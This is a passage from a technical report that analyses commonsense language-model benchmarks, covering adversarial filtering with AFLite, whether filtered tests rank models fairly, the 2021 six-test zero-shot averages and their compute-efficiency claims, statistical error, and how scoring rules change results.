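Filtering left WinoGrande with 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the 47,000. To measure the effect, Sakaguchi and colleagues reduced each question's embedding to the one number that varies most across questions. They then compared the distribution of that number between questions with answer 1 and questions with answer 2, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Filtering reduced the divergence from 2.53 to 0.12. Removing a similar number of questions at random left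 it at 2.51. A filter based on which words tend to go with which answer only reduced it to 2.42, so the pattern in the embeddings was not mainly about single words.

The drop to 0.12 shows that AFLite was effective on the embeddings it was filtering. Another model would represent the questions differently, so this measurement doesn't show what patterns that model would find.

RoBERTa did no better than guessing on the filtered test when trained on the 9,248 filtered training questions. When trained on 10,234 questions from the whole collection, including ones that AFLite had removed, it scored 74.7% on the same test, and with all 40,938 it scored 79.1%. If the removed questions had contained only giveaways that the test questions lacked, training on them should not have helped. So either they also helped RoBERTa learn to work out who a sentence refers to, or some of the giveaways remained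 in the test.

Bisk and colleagues filtered PIQA with AFLite too, using embeddings from a BERT-Large model that they had fine-tuned on 5,000 questions. They also used AFLite to split the questions into training, development and test sets, so the filter affected all three.

### Whether the filter hurts its own model more

A filter built on one model's successes might be unfair to that model. The four papers do not agree on this.

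| Test | Filtering model | What the filter did | Human checks | Test score of the filtering model | Test scores of other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | SAN | dropped 68% of triples | after filtering | 39.8% | DocQA 38.5%, QANet 36.5% |
| HellaSwag | BERT-Large | replaced wrong endings | after filtering | 47.3% | GPT 41.7%, BERT-Base 40.5% |
| WinoGrande | RoBERTa | dropped about 74% of questions | before filtering | 79.1% | BERT 64.9% |
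| PIQA | BERT-Large | dropped questions | before filtering | 66.8% | GPT 69.2%, RoBERTa 77.1% |

BERT came last on PIQA and first on HellaSwag, although both teams had used it to filter out easy questions. Bisk and colleagues were not surprised by the PIQA result, because they had built the test to be hard for BERT, which beat GPT on most other tests at the time. But BERT trailed GPT by only 2.4 points on about 3,000 questions, roughly two standard errors. Fine-tuning was also unstable, especially for BERT, and some settings left it near chance. The filter plausibly explains BERT's last place, but bad luck in training could account for some of the gap.

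A model can also rank first even if the filter lowered its score. On WinoGrande, RoBERTa beat BERT, its only serious rival, by 14 points, so the filter could have lowered RoBERTa's score by ten points without changing the order. HellaSwag didn't test RoBERTa, which came out the same year, so BERT-Large wasn't compared with a stronger model. Measuring how much a filter penalizes a model requires comparing the same models before and after filtering, with several different filters.

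### The case for filtering

Le Bras had helped to build both WinoGrande and PIQA, and the most thorough defence of AFLite is his. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, begin with the ideal that AFLite approximates. From a dataset *D*, find the subset *S* of at least *n* questions on which simple classifiers do worst:

choose S ⊂ D, with |S| ≥ n, to minimise R(S)

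*R* is the average accuracy of a classifier on questions that it did not train on. Computing it exactly means averaging over every way of splitting *S* into training and test questions, and there are too many. But if every split holds out the same number of questions, *R* is also the average of the scores from step 4, which measure how often classifiers get each question right when it is held out. Removing the highest-scoring questions therefore lowers the average. This isn't guaranteed to find the best subset, because removing some questions changes what the classifiers learn about the rest, so AFLite retrains them in every round.

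The team first tried this on artificial data, where they knew which patterns were false. They placed points of two colours in rings, so that no straight line could separate the colours, and then gave 75% of the points extra numbers that revealed the colour. A linear classifier scored 83.5% before filtering and 50.7% afterwards. A more flexible classifier, which could learn the rings, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. The method's supporters want it to do the same with real questions, removing the shortcut and leaving the task.

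The tests on real data used SNLI, 550,000 sentence pairs for which a model must say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the full set to 62.6% on the filtered one. Training it on a random subset of the same size lowered its accuracy by only about four points, so the small size of the filtered set explains little of the drop. Repeating the rounds also mattered, since RoBERTa still scored 72.1% when the filter used one model and a single pass, more like ReCoRD's.

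Filtering with a weaker model still lowered a stronger model's accuracy. When the filter used embeddings from ESIM, a system older than BERT, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 13.7 points to 78.9%.

Filtering also improved what models learned. RoBERTa was trained on 182,000 filtered sentence pairs and tested on HANS, a set of pairs that share most of their words but don't follow from each other. On one type of pair it scored 94.1%, compared with 88.4% after training on all 550,000 pairs and 56.6% after training on a random 182,000. The gains were smaller elsewhere, and on pairs that need world knowledge the random subset did best (56.4%, compared with 53.9% for the filtered one). With images, training on filtered data beat training on a random subset of the same size, but not training on the full dataset.

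This is good evidence for filtering *training* data, but the main purpose of filtering in the four filtered tests was to make the *test* questions harder, and the evidence for that use is weaker. Human accuracy on SNLI also fell after filtering, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite may remove questions that are just easy, and suggest that later filters try to keep human accuracy unchanged.

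Filtering out questions that a model answers correctly can lower the model's accuracy more than a person's, even if the two were equally accurate before. Suppose a model and a person each get 80 of 100 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If somebody removes 50 questions that the model got right, the model gets 30 of the remaining 50, or 60%, while the person still gets about 80%. So the smaller drop for people, and the large gaps between people and machines in the papers of 2018–19, partly reflect how the teams picked the questions.

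### Whether a filtered test ranks models fairly

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, compared results before and after filtering, which the earlier papers had not done. They used 18 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and four tests that nobody had yet filtered. Two were SNLI and MNLI, which resembles SNLI but has more kinds of text. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice commonsense tests and closer to the six in this report. For those two, the team used WinoGrande's settings.

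They filtered each test 18 times, once with each model's embeddings, and averaged over three random runs. They also changed AFLite so that its classifiers trained only on the training questions and were then tested on the evaluation questions. Separately, they fine-tuned all 18 models on the full training sets and ranked them on every filtered version.

Filtering with a stronger model made the questions harder for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI questions, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, with chance at about 33%. Filtering also changed the ranking of the models, and the new ranking depended on which model did the filtering. These changes were worst on SNLI and MNLI. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, the stronger models still tended to score higher, though their exact order varied.

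When a model took a test that its own pretrained version had filtered, it usually dropped several places in the ranking and never rose. Only the weakest models kept their place, because they were already at the bottom. BERT's last place on PIQA fits this pattern.

Filtering also left a higher share of questions that people disagree about. Five workers had labelled each of the SNLI and MNLI validation questions. On MNLI, average agreement fell from 88.5% to 73.2% after filtering with the strongest model. The questions removed in the first round had agreement of about 91%. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of the remaining questions were truly hard, how many ambiguous and how many mislabelled. They point out that disagreement can be informative if models are tested on predicting the spread of human answers, but a plain accuracy score doesn't measure that.

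The team is fairly cautious in their conclusions. Some changes in ranking are inevitable when every score drops into a narrow range just above chance, because a few questions then decide which model is ahead. They fine-tuned all of their models and did not test GPT-3 or similar models. They recommend evaluating a wide range of models on a filtered test, and not using the filtering model to judge how hard the test is. They suggest that combining several filtering models might make the result fairer, though it would not stop the filter from keeping contested questions.

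Bowman, who was also on the Phang team, and Dahl went further in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) and argued against relying on filters at all. They agreed that the older tests had serious problems, but wanted to fix them directly, with questions that cover the full skill, consistent labels and enough questions to detect small differences. A filter provides none of these by itself. But consistent labels would not have stopped BERT from recognising SWAG's machine-written endings, so test makers still need a way to search for giveaways.

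More recent tests suggest that the damage depends on how aggressively the filter removes questions. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, started with 2,665 questions and removed those that all seven models in a fixed pool answered correctly, leaving 1,696. To check for unfairness, the paper repeated the selection with six models at a time and tested the seventh. Scores fell by 8–16%, but the models ranked in the same order as on the full set. This filter removed about a third of the questions using seven models, while AFLite removed three quarters of WinoGrande's questions using one.

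How a filter changes the ranking also depends on the difficulty levels at which models differ. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a test as a set of weights on levels of difficulty, with every question adding the same weight at its own level. Two models that differ only on hard questions look nearly tied on a mostly easy test and clearly separated on a harder one, and both results are valid. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of spotting grammar mistakes in 30 languages, makes a similar point about its own scores. It kept most of the items that fooled at least four of five models and few of those that fooled none. It attributes the models' near-chance scores to this selection, not to a general inability to spot mistakes. The same caution applies to the 2019 claim that models "struggle" with HellaSwag.

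### What the filters still guarantee in 2026

WinoGrande's filter guarantees only that a logistic regression trained on 10,000 of the questions, using embeddings from one 2019 RoBERTa model, can't reliably predict the answers to the rest. PIQA's filter guarantees the same for BERT embeddings. HellaSwag's guarantees only that BERT-Large had trouble picking out the wrong endings, and the human checks weakened even that. None of these guarantees covers a stronger model, and the experiments above suggest that the protection fades quickly. The teams expected this. Zellers and colleagues wrote that once models solve HellaSwag, people should use newer models to build another test in the same format, and Sakaguchi and colleagues called for datasets that change as models improve.

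AFLite can also leave giveaways in place. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) ran it on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and compared it with the paper's own method, which targets six surface cues such as differences in style. The paper cut the test to 476 pairs of answers with each method, then trained a detector on the surface cues. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after the targeted method. Both versions ranked models about equally faithfully. The targeted method had an advantage because the detector used the same cues that the method was designed to remove. But the result fits with AFLite's design, which drops questions that a model answers easily for any reason, rather than looking for particular flaws.

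Much of the protection these filters provide is irrelevant to a zero-shot test, because all four look for patterns that a model can learn from thousands of practice questions, and a zero-shot model is given no practice questions. The filters may also have removed some patterns that are common in ordinary text, which a zero-shot model can still use, but that was not their purpose.

The unfairness that Phang and colleagues found has probably faded too. It mainly affected models that shared a pretrained version with the filter, and the language models now compared on these tests are not fine-tuned copies of BERT or RoBERTa. HellaSwag is a partial exception. GPT wrote its wrong endings, so the test may still be slightly harder for models that assign probabilities in a similar way. Anyone building a newer test has to check for unfairness again. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical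 safety, the designers worried that models from the same families as their filters would score too high. Two of the five families did score higher than outside models, which the designers attributed to those families' strong safety training.

The most lasting effect of filtering is probably the concentration of doubtful questions. A model of 2026 can answer many questions that were hard for RoBERTa in 2019, but greater ability doesn't help when the answer key is wrong. For ReCoRD and HellaSwag, people checked the questions after filtering, so they could remove some of the bad ones that remained. For WinoGrande and PIQA, people checked the questions before filtering. As a hypothetical upper limit, if 2% of WinoGrande's 47,000 questions were flawed and AFLite kept all of them, they would make up nearly 8% of the final 12,282. The majority vote of three workers disagreed with the answer key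 on about 6% of the development questions, or roughly 75 of 1,267, while a one-point difference between two strong models is about 13 questions.

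## Scores on the whole suite, from GPT-3 to 2026

Brown and colleagues ran GPT-3 on all six tests in 2020 but did not group them. They reported ReCoRD as one of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, and the other five in separate sections on completing stories, resolving pronouns and answering commonsense questions. Researchers at Meta grouped the six a year later, in two papers that shared two authors.

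*NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, October 2021) proposed adding three normalisation steps to each layer of a language model to keep the numbers passing through it at a steady scale. To test this, the team trained models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters and averaged their zero-shot scores on HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, StoryCloze and OpenBookQA. The largest ordinary model averaged 66.3% and the largest modified one 68.7%, but the modified model also had a different activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each layer. When both models had the new function and trained for a similar time, the gap narrowed to 1.3 points (66.8% against 68.1%). People have since used the suite in much the same way, comparing the average scores of two designs that differ by a point or two.

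In December, Artetxe and colleagues added ReCoRD, the last of the six tests. The two papers seem to share some models as well as authors, since the ordinary 2.7-billion-parameter model has identical scores on all five shared tests. Both also copied GPT-3's results from Brown and colleagues, with at least one error, since the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 has 58.0% on WinoGrande in one paper and 58.7% in the other.

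### Choosing tests by their results

Artetxe and colleagues wanted to measure accuracy because a model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text, doesn't always indicate how well it will do a task. GPT-3's results had varied a lot from task to task, so they kept tasks on which GPT-3 had improved with size or with solved examples in the prompt.

ReCoRD, HellaSwag and PIQA qualified because GPT-3 had done well on them and every increase in its size had raised the score. WinoGrande, StoryCloze and OpenBookQA qualified because examples had helped. For these, at least one GPT-3 model of up to 6.7 billion parameters had to score at least two points higher with examples than without them, and at least two points higher than always giving the most common answer would. WinoGrande only just passed, because only the 6.7-billion-parameter model gained enough (2.9 points). With examples,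 the scores of the other five models small enough to count changed by between −0.7 and +0.5 points. The 2.9-point gain was probably not luck, since the 175-billion-parameter model gained 7.5.

Shleifer and colleagues had chosen their five tasks for a similar reason, because GPT-3 did well on them at small sizes and improved with size. On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 improved only up to 2.7 billion parameters, the size of their own largest model. The next larger GPT-3 model scored lower.

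This way of choosing tests weakens any general claim that bigger models are better. Suppose somebody runs 40 tests on small and large models and reports only the six on which the large ones did best. The reported results would be true, but they would leave out the other 34 tests, and an average over the six would probably overstate how much size helps on a typical task.

The trend on the six tests is solid, though. Meta trained dense models (ordinary networks, not mixtures of experts) on different text from GPT-3's, and their scores rose on all six tests at every step from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. This is a proper replication because nobody had used these models to choose the tests.

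The rule is also less of a problem for the paper's main question, whether mixture-of-experts models do better than dense ones for the same amount of computation. All the GPT-3 models were dense, so the choice didn't obviously favour either kind. A zero-shot average can still miss a weakness. When Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned their 207-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on HellaSwag, its score fell from 70.5% to 42.2%, although the same method greatly improved their 2.7-billion-parameter dense model. They thought another method might suit mixture-of-experts models better.

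Choosing tests by their results can be useful, since a test on which every model guesses can't show which one is better. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still did this five years later, with small models. It kept HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and two other tests because their scores differed by at least two points between training set-ups and ranked them in roughly the same order as the models' loss on held-out text. It dropped OpenBookQA. However, tests chosen for agreeing with the loss can't then serve as independent evidence that the loss is a good guide.

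### The 2021 results

The table shows seven of the models compared. Artetxe and colleagues estimated the compute in ZFLOPs (one ZFLOP is 10²¹ arithmetic operations). All scores are zero-shot percentages, and the GPT-3 rows come from Brown and colleagues.

| Model | Cost | ReCoRD | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | StoryCloze | OpenBookQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 125M | 0.36 | 70.8 | 33.7 | 64.6 | 52.0 | 63.3 | 35.6 | 53.3 |
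| GPT-3 2.7B | 7.08 | 86.2 | 62.8 | 75.6 | 62.3 | 77.2 | 53.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 17.12 | 88.6 | 67.4 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 77.7 | 50.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-3 175B | 430.17 | 90.2 | 78.9 | 81.0 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 57.6 | 76.9 |
| Meta dense 6.7B | 17.12 | 87.5 | 70.2 | 78.2 | 64.7 | 80.5 | 51.8 | 72.2 |
| Meta dense 13B | 32.67 | 88.5 | 73.7 | 79.0 | 67.6 | 80.9 | 55.4 | 74.2 |
| Meta mixture-of-experts 1.1T | 22.27 | 88.0 | 78.6 | 80.3 | 66.4 | 81.8 | 55.2 | 75.0 |

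The 1.1-trillion-parameter model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, scored within two points of the largest GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the computation.

To check their own code, Artetxe and colleagues also tested the largest GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid API. They skipped ReCoRD because of the price. The model averaged 74.1% on the other five tests, compared with 74.2% in the published figures. The largest difference was 1.2 points, or six questions, on OpenBookQA.

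The paper mainly compares the 1.1T model with the dense 6.7B model. It treats the two as about equal in compute, though the 1.1T model used 30% more. The 1.1T model leads by an average of 2.9 points per test, or 17.4 points in total across the six tests. Almost half of that total, 8.4 points, comes from HellaSwag.

The 1.1T model leads the dense 13B model by 0.9 points, almost entirely because of HellaSwag. Without HellaSwag, both models average 74.3%. The 1.1T model scores higher on HellaSwag, PIQA and StoryCloze and lower on the other three tests. Even a tie would be a good result for the 1.1T model, because the 13B model took about one and a half times as much compute to train.

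HellaSwag has this much influence because its scores vary the most. From the smallest GPT-3 to the largest, its score rises by 45.2 points, while the other five rise by 16.4 to 22.0. The average weights all six tests equally, but HellaSwag accounts for about a third of the total rise. So a flaw in HellaSwag, such as a giveaway in its machine-written endings, matters more than a flaw in one of the other tests.

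### From an average to a claim about efficiency

Artetxe and colleagues turned these averages into a statement about cost: a dense model needs so many times as much computing to reach the same score. No dense model has exactly the same score as a given mixture-of-experts model, so they estimated the cost from the nearest dense models on either side. If the target score is *t*, the dense model just below it scores *t*₁ at cost *c*₁, and the one just above scores *t*₂ at cost *c*₂, then

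c(t) = exp(log c₁ + r × (log c₂ − log c₁)), where r = (t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The 207-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model averaged 70.75% and used 4.53 ZFLOPs. The dense 2.7B model averaged 69.58% with 7.08 ZFLOPs, and the dense 6.7B model averaged 72.15% with 17.12. The mixture-of-experts score is 45% of the way between the two dense scores, so a dense model would need an estimated 10.6 ZFLOPs to match it, about 2.3 times as much compute. Without HellaSwag, the same calculation gives 1.9 times.

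The same interpolation gives a fairer comparison for the 1.1T model, which used more computing than the dense 6.7B model and less than the 13B. A dense model that used the same amount would average about 73.0%, so the 1.1T model leads by roughly two points, or roughly one without HellaSwag. The conclusion that mixture-of-experts models use computing more efficiently still holds, but the size of their advantage depends a lot on HellaSwag.

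### Scores as a share of the distance from chance

A common way to correct for the tests' different chance levels is to assume that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If the chance level is *c*, its score is then

s = k + (1 − k) × c, so k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

For example, a score of 64.5% on WinoGrande, where chance is 50%, becomes 14.5/50, or 29%. The table rescales the seven models' scores this way, using 18.4% as the chance level for ReCoRD.

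| Model | ReCoRD | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | StoryCloze | OpenBookQA | Adjusted average | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 125M | 64 | 12 | 29 | 4 | 27 | 14 | 25.0 | 53.3 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 83 | 50 | 51 | 25 | 54 | 37 | 50.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 86 | 57 | 56 | 29 | 55 | 34 | 52.8 | 71.1 |
| GPT-3 175B | 88 | 72 | 62 | 40 | 66 | 43 | 62.0 | 76.9 |
| Meta dense 6.7B | 85 | 60 | 56 | 29 | 61 | 36 | 54.6 | 72.2 |
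| Meta dense 13B | 86 | 65 | 58 | 35 | 62 | 41 | 57.7 | 74.2 |
| Meta mixture-of-experts 1.1T | 85 | 71 | 61 | 33 | 64 | 40 | 59.0 | 75.0 |

The models stay in the same order when scores are measured from the level of guessing. The smallest GPT-3 gets more than half of the raw marks but covers only a quarter of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, and much of that quarter comes from ReCoRD. The largest GPT-3 covers the smallest share of that distance on WinoGrande, although its raw score there (70.2%) is well above its 57.6% on OpenBookQA.

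The correction gives more weight to the two-option tests, where one raw point becomes two adjusted points, compared with 1.33 on HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. This reduces HellaSwag's share of the 1.1T model's lead over the dense 6.7B model from 48% to 42%.

The formula's assumption is crude. A model that can rule out two of the four options on an OpenBookQA question, but can't choose between the other two, will get half of such questions right, and the formula counts part of that as knowledge. The formula also gives a negative share if a model does worse than chance. It still compares tests better than raw percentages do.

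### How much of a difference is luck

If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score, which is roughly how far the score would typically move with a different set of *n* questions, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 is about 2.2 points on OpenBookQA, 1.3 on WinoGrande, 1.0 on PIQA and StoryCloze, 0.5 on HellaSwag and 0.3 on ReCoRD. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) lists almost the same standard errors for its own models on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and OpenBookQA.

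The standard error of the six-test average is about half a point. OpenBookQA alone accounts for more than half of the average's variance, though it has fewer than 2% of the questions. In the efficiency calculation above, raising the mixture-of-experts model's average by half a point would raise its estimated advantage by nearly 20%.

GPT-3's score on OpenBookQA falls from 53.0% to 50.4% as the model grows from 2.7 to 6.7 billion parameters, a difference of 13 questions (265 right against 252). Both models answered the same questions, so whether 13 is a large difference depends on how many questions only one of them got right. If there were 100 of these and each was equally likely to go either way, the difference would typically be about ten questions, and 13 would be unremarkable. Meta's dense models of the same two sizes scored 49.6% and 51.8%, so the smaller GPT-3 model probably got a lucky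 score and there was no real decline.

None of this includes variation from training. Two models with the same design and data but different random starting values will score somewhat differently. *Recursive Inference Scaling* (Alabdulmohsin and Zhai, 2025) compares 600-million-parameter models that run some of their layers several times, and reports one OpenBookQA score as 39.0 ± 0.3. On 500 questions, 0.3 points is one or two questions, which is too small to include the error from sampling the questions, so the ± must describe some other kind of variation. Readers need to know which kind a ± describes when they compare scores on these tests.

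Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, tested whether they could add a memory to a mixture-of-experts model without making it worse. They decided in advance to accept a loss of at most one point on the average of four tests, including HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. To account for training luck, they trained each design three times from different random starting values. The 95% interval for the change in score was −0.14 to +0.04 points for one family of models, well within the limit, and −1.66 to +1.35 for the other, which they called inconclusive. Few papers that use these tests are this careful, though *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which ran each of its small models through the tests once, does not claim that small differences are significant.

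### Which tests researchers still use

In 2025 and 2026, people mostly use these tests to compare small models or to monitor larger ones during training. Many run the tests with the LM Evaluation Harness, a free program from the research group EleutherAI that gives every model the same prompts. HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande appear in most of these comparisons. OpenBookQA appears in some, and ReCoRD and StoryCloze have mostly disappeared.

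*HobbyLM* (2026) describes a family of language models built on a small budget and averages scores on seven zero-shot tests, four of them from the suite. The ranking follows the amount of training text more closely than the number of parameters. The models that ranked above its own 500-million-parameter model had trained on 7.5 to 900 times as much text. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares cutting down a large model with training a small one from scratch, and uses the same four tests among its eight. It marks differences smaller than the standard error in grey, and treats a score near chance as a sign that the cut-down model has lost the ability being tested.

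| Paper | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | OpenBookQA | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HobbyLM* | yes | yes | yes | yes | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, BoolQ |
| *Small LLMs* | yes | yes | yes | yes | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, BoolQ, SciQ |
| *L20-Edu-135M* | yes | yes | yes | no | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, LAMBADA |
| Javat and Kazakov | yes | yes | yes | no | ARC-Easy |
| *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation* | yes | yes | yes | dropped | ARC-Challenge, COPA |

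ARC and SciQ consist of science questions, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. In COPA the model identifies causes and effects, and in LAMBADA it predicts the last word of a passage. These tests have replaced ReCoRD and StoryCloze in the averages, so a "zero-shot average" from 2026 can't be compared with one from 2021.

The number of solved examples in the prompt also varies. *RePro* (2025), a study of rewriting web text for training, runs WinoGrande and OpenBookQA zero-shot, PIQA with ten examples, and HellaSwag both ways. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) uses ten examples for HellaSwag and five for WinoGrande, following the Open LLM Leaderboard, an older public ranking. It describes HellaSwag as easy for people but "challenging for state-of-the-art models", which was true in 2019 but no longer is.

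A few papers still use ReCoRD. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses it, along with HellaSwag, PIQA and OpenBookQA, to test whether artificial data early in training helps a model later. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) uses it as part of SuperGLUE.

StoryCloze has mostly survived in altered forms:

- *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses XStoryCloze, a multilingual version, with 1,511 stories in each of English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi.
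- *GSLM2* (2026) tests a model that works directly with speech, and plays it spoken versions of the stories. In one version, the wrong ending is simply the right ending to a different story. With only one such ending per story, scores differed so much between training runs that this version was unreliable for choosing between models.
- *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) has models write the fifth sentence themselves for 200 of the stories, and uses Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge which ending is better.

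None of these papers explains why ReCoRD and StoryCloze dropped out of the usual list, but there are some likely reasons. ReCoRD had little room left for improvement by 2020. The largest GPT-3 came within about a point of the human score, and going from 13 to 175 billion parameters had added only 1.2 points for 13 times the computing. ReCoRD also takes a lot of computing to run, because its passages are long and the program has to score every candidate name separately. The original StoryCloze team asked people to fill in a form to get the data, which is awkward for a program that downloads its tests automatically. Habit probably matters too, because once most papers report HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, a new paper needs them for comparison.

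Tests with the same name can also differ. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, OpenBookQA consists of all 5,957 questions, not just the 500 test questions, and each prompt includes the science fact that the question writer worked from. The resulting score is hardly comparable with the OpenBookQA score in Meta's average.

### Where the tests no longer tell models apart

A test stops being useful when every model guesses or when every model gets nearly everything right. Very small models often score near chance on WinoGrande. In *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)*, Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma (2026) replaced part of each layer of a small language model with a learned memory. Their model scored 51.46% on WinoGrande, and the ordinary model scored 50.51%. They suggested that the memory might be particularly suited to working out who or what a pronoun refers to, but called the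 result preliminary because it came from one run.

The two models differ by 12 questions, 652 right against 640, where guessing would get about 634 with a standard deviation of 18. Neither score is distinguishable from guessing, so the result is no evidence that either model can resolve pronouns. The ordinary model was ahead on every other test. On HellaSwag both models scored about 27%, where chance is 25%, which left hardly any room for a gap. This weakens the inference Zanarini and colleagues drew from the models being closest on that test, which they took as a hint that completing sentences depends less on the part they had replaced.

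OpenBookQA can cause the same problem in an average. *Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) tested a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. At 125 million parameters, the new model beat the standard one by an average of 1.4 points on eight tests. OpenBookQA accounted for 4.2 of the 10.6 points gained, summed over the eight tests, but its score only rose from 23.8% to 28.0%, and guessing gives 25%. The new design also did better at 1.2 billion parameters, so the improvement may well be real, but the OpenBookQA scores are weak evidence for it.

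HellaSwag is more useful at this scale because only its scores clearly show whether more training helped. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* tested five models in the 1.7-billion-parameter class about halfway through training and again at the end. All five gained 2.9 to 3.6 points on HellaSwag and 0.4 to 3.2 points on WinoGrande. On OpenBookQA, two gained, one stayed the same and two got worse.

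OpenBookQA does not separate larger base models well either. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) ran 14 open base models through the same program, including versions of Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Olmo 3, and all scored between 41.0% and 46.8%. If 14 equally good models each answered their own random set of 500 questions, the gap between the best and worst would typically be about 7.5 points. These 14 models answered the same questions, which narrows the gap expected from chance, so some of their 5.8-point gap may reflect ability. Ranking them by this test would still be unwise.

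Other scores show that results like those of 2021 now take far fewer resources. Vollmer, working alone, trained a base model that scored 75.2% on HellaSwag, less than four points below the largest GPT-3. The model uses about 1.2 billion of its parameters in each of its two passes over a token.

Strong chat models have little room left to improve on some of these tests. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag with ten solved examples in the prompt, about the same as the human score. It scored 87.5% on WinoGrande with five examples, leaving more room to improve.

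Chat models have also scored near the top on OpenBookQA when they see all four options and write their answer. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models with different prompts, including some that told the model to answer as an expert. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best score, 96.6%, one question ahead of GPT-4.1-mini at 96.4%, and both beat the human score. The prompt made a much bigger difference than the model. GPT-4.1 scored 79.4% with a plain question and 94.4% when told to answer as an expert, while Google's Gemma 3 12B fell from 85.4% to 32.8% when asked to think step by step. The evaluation program took the first suitable letter in a reply as the answer, so some of these swings may come from misread replies.

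Developers of the largest models now have other ways to make the decisions for which Meta used the six-test average. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model whose developers also asked how much more computing the baseline would need to match a new design. They compared designs by their loss on held-out general text, science, mathematics, code and several languages. Two alternative designs were 0.94 and 1.03 times as efficient as the baseline per arithmetic operation. The six-test average couldn't distinguish figures that close, because half a point of sampling error is enough to move the estimate by more than the gap between them.

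## How the scoring rule changes the result

The rule that picks an answer from a model's probabilities can change the model's score by more than 20 points. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) tested the largest GPT-3 model on the same 500 OpenBookQA questions under different rules. It scored 33.2% under one rule and 58.0% under another. That 24.8-point gap is larger than the 22-point gap between the smallest GPT-3 model and the largest, which has 1,400 times as many parameters.

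### The four rules in the 2021 average

Artetxe and colleagues used four scoring rules for their six tests. In these rules, *q* is the question, *a* is an answer of *n* tokens, and log P(a | q) is the answer's log-likelihood given the question. For WinoGrande, *p* is the words before the blank and *s* is the words after it.

- Sum scoring (ReCoRD): log P(a | q)
- Mean scoring (HellaSwag, PIQA, StoryCloze): log P(a | q) / n
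- Unconditional normalisation (OpenBookQA): log P(a | q) − log P(a | "Answer:")
- Suffix scoring (WinoGrande): log P(s | p, a)

Without mean scoring, the score would heavily penalize longer endings. If each token has a log-probability of about −2, ten extra tokens lower an ending's total by 20, a factor of nearly 500 million in probability, however sensible the ending is. HellaSwag's endings often differ in length by about ten tokens.

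Suffix scoring counts only the words after the blank. If the program also scored "Robert" and "Samuel", the more common name would have an advantage unrelated to who got up earlier. The words after the blank are the same for both names, so adding their scores picks the same answer as averaging them.

OpenBookQA's options include phrases that a model would rarely write, such as "a steel spoon". Subtracting the log-likelihood after a neutral prompt measures how much the question raises the probability of the phrase. By Bayes' rule,

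P(a | q) / P(a) = P(q | a) / P(q)

and P(q) is the same for every option. So, in theory, this rule picks the answer that makes the question most probable, which is the same idea as suffix scoring. In practice a model's probabilities only roughly obey the equation, and P(a | "Answer:") is a crude estimate of P(a).

ReCoRD's options are names, and mean scoring favours long ones because their later words are nearly certain once the first has appeared. In the question about "Stairway to Heaven", for example, a model might give "Taurus" a probability of 0.05, "Led" 0.01, and "Zeppelin" after "Led" 0.99. If each word counts as one token and the rest of the sentence is ignored, the log-probabilities sum to −3.00 for "Taurus" and −4.62 for "Led Zeppelin", so sum scoring correctly picks "Taurus". The means are −3.00 and −2.31, so mean scoring picks "Led Zeppelin". Sum scoring has the opposite weakness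 of favouring short names.

### One question, three answers

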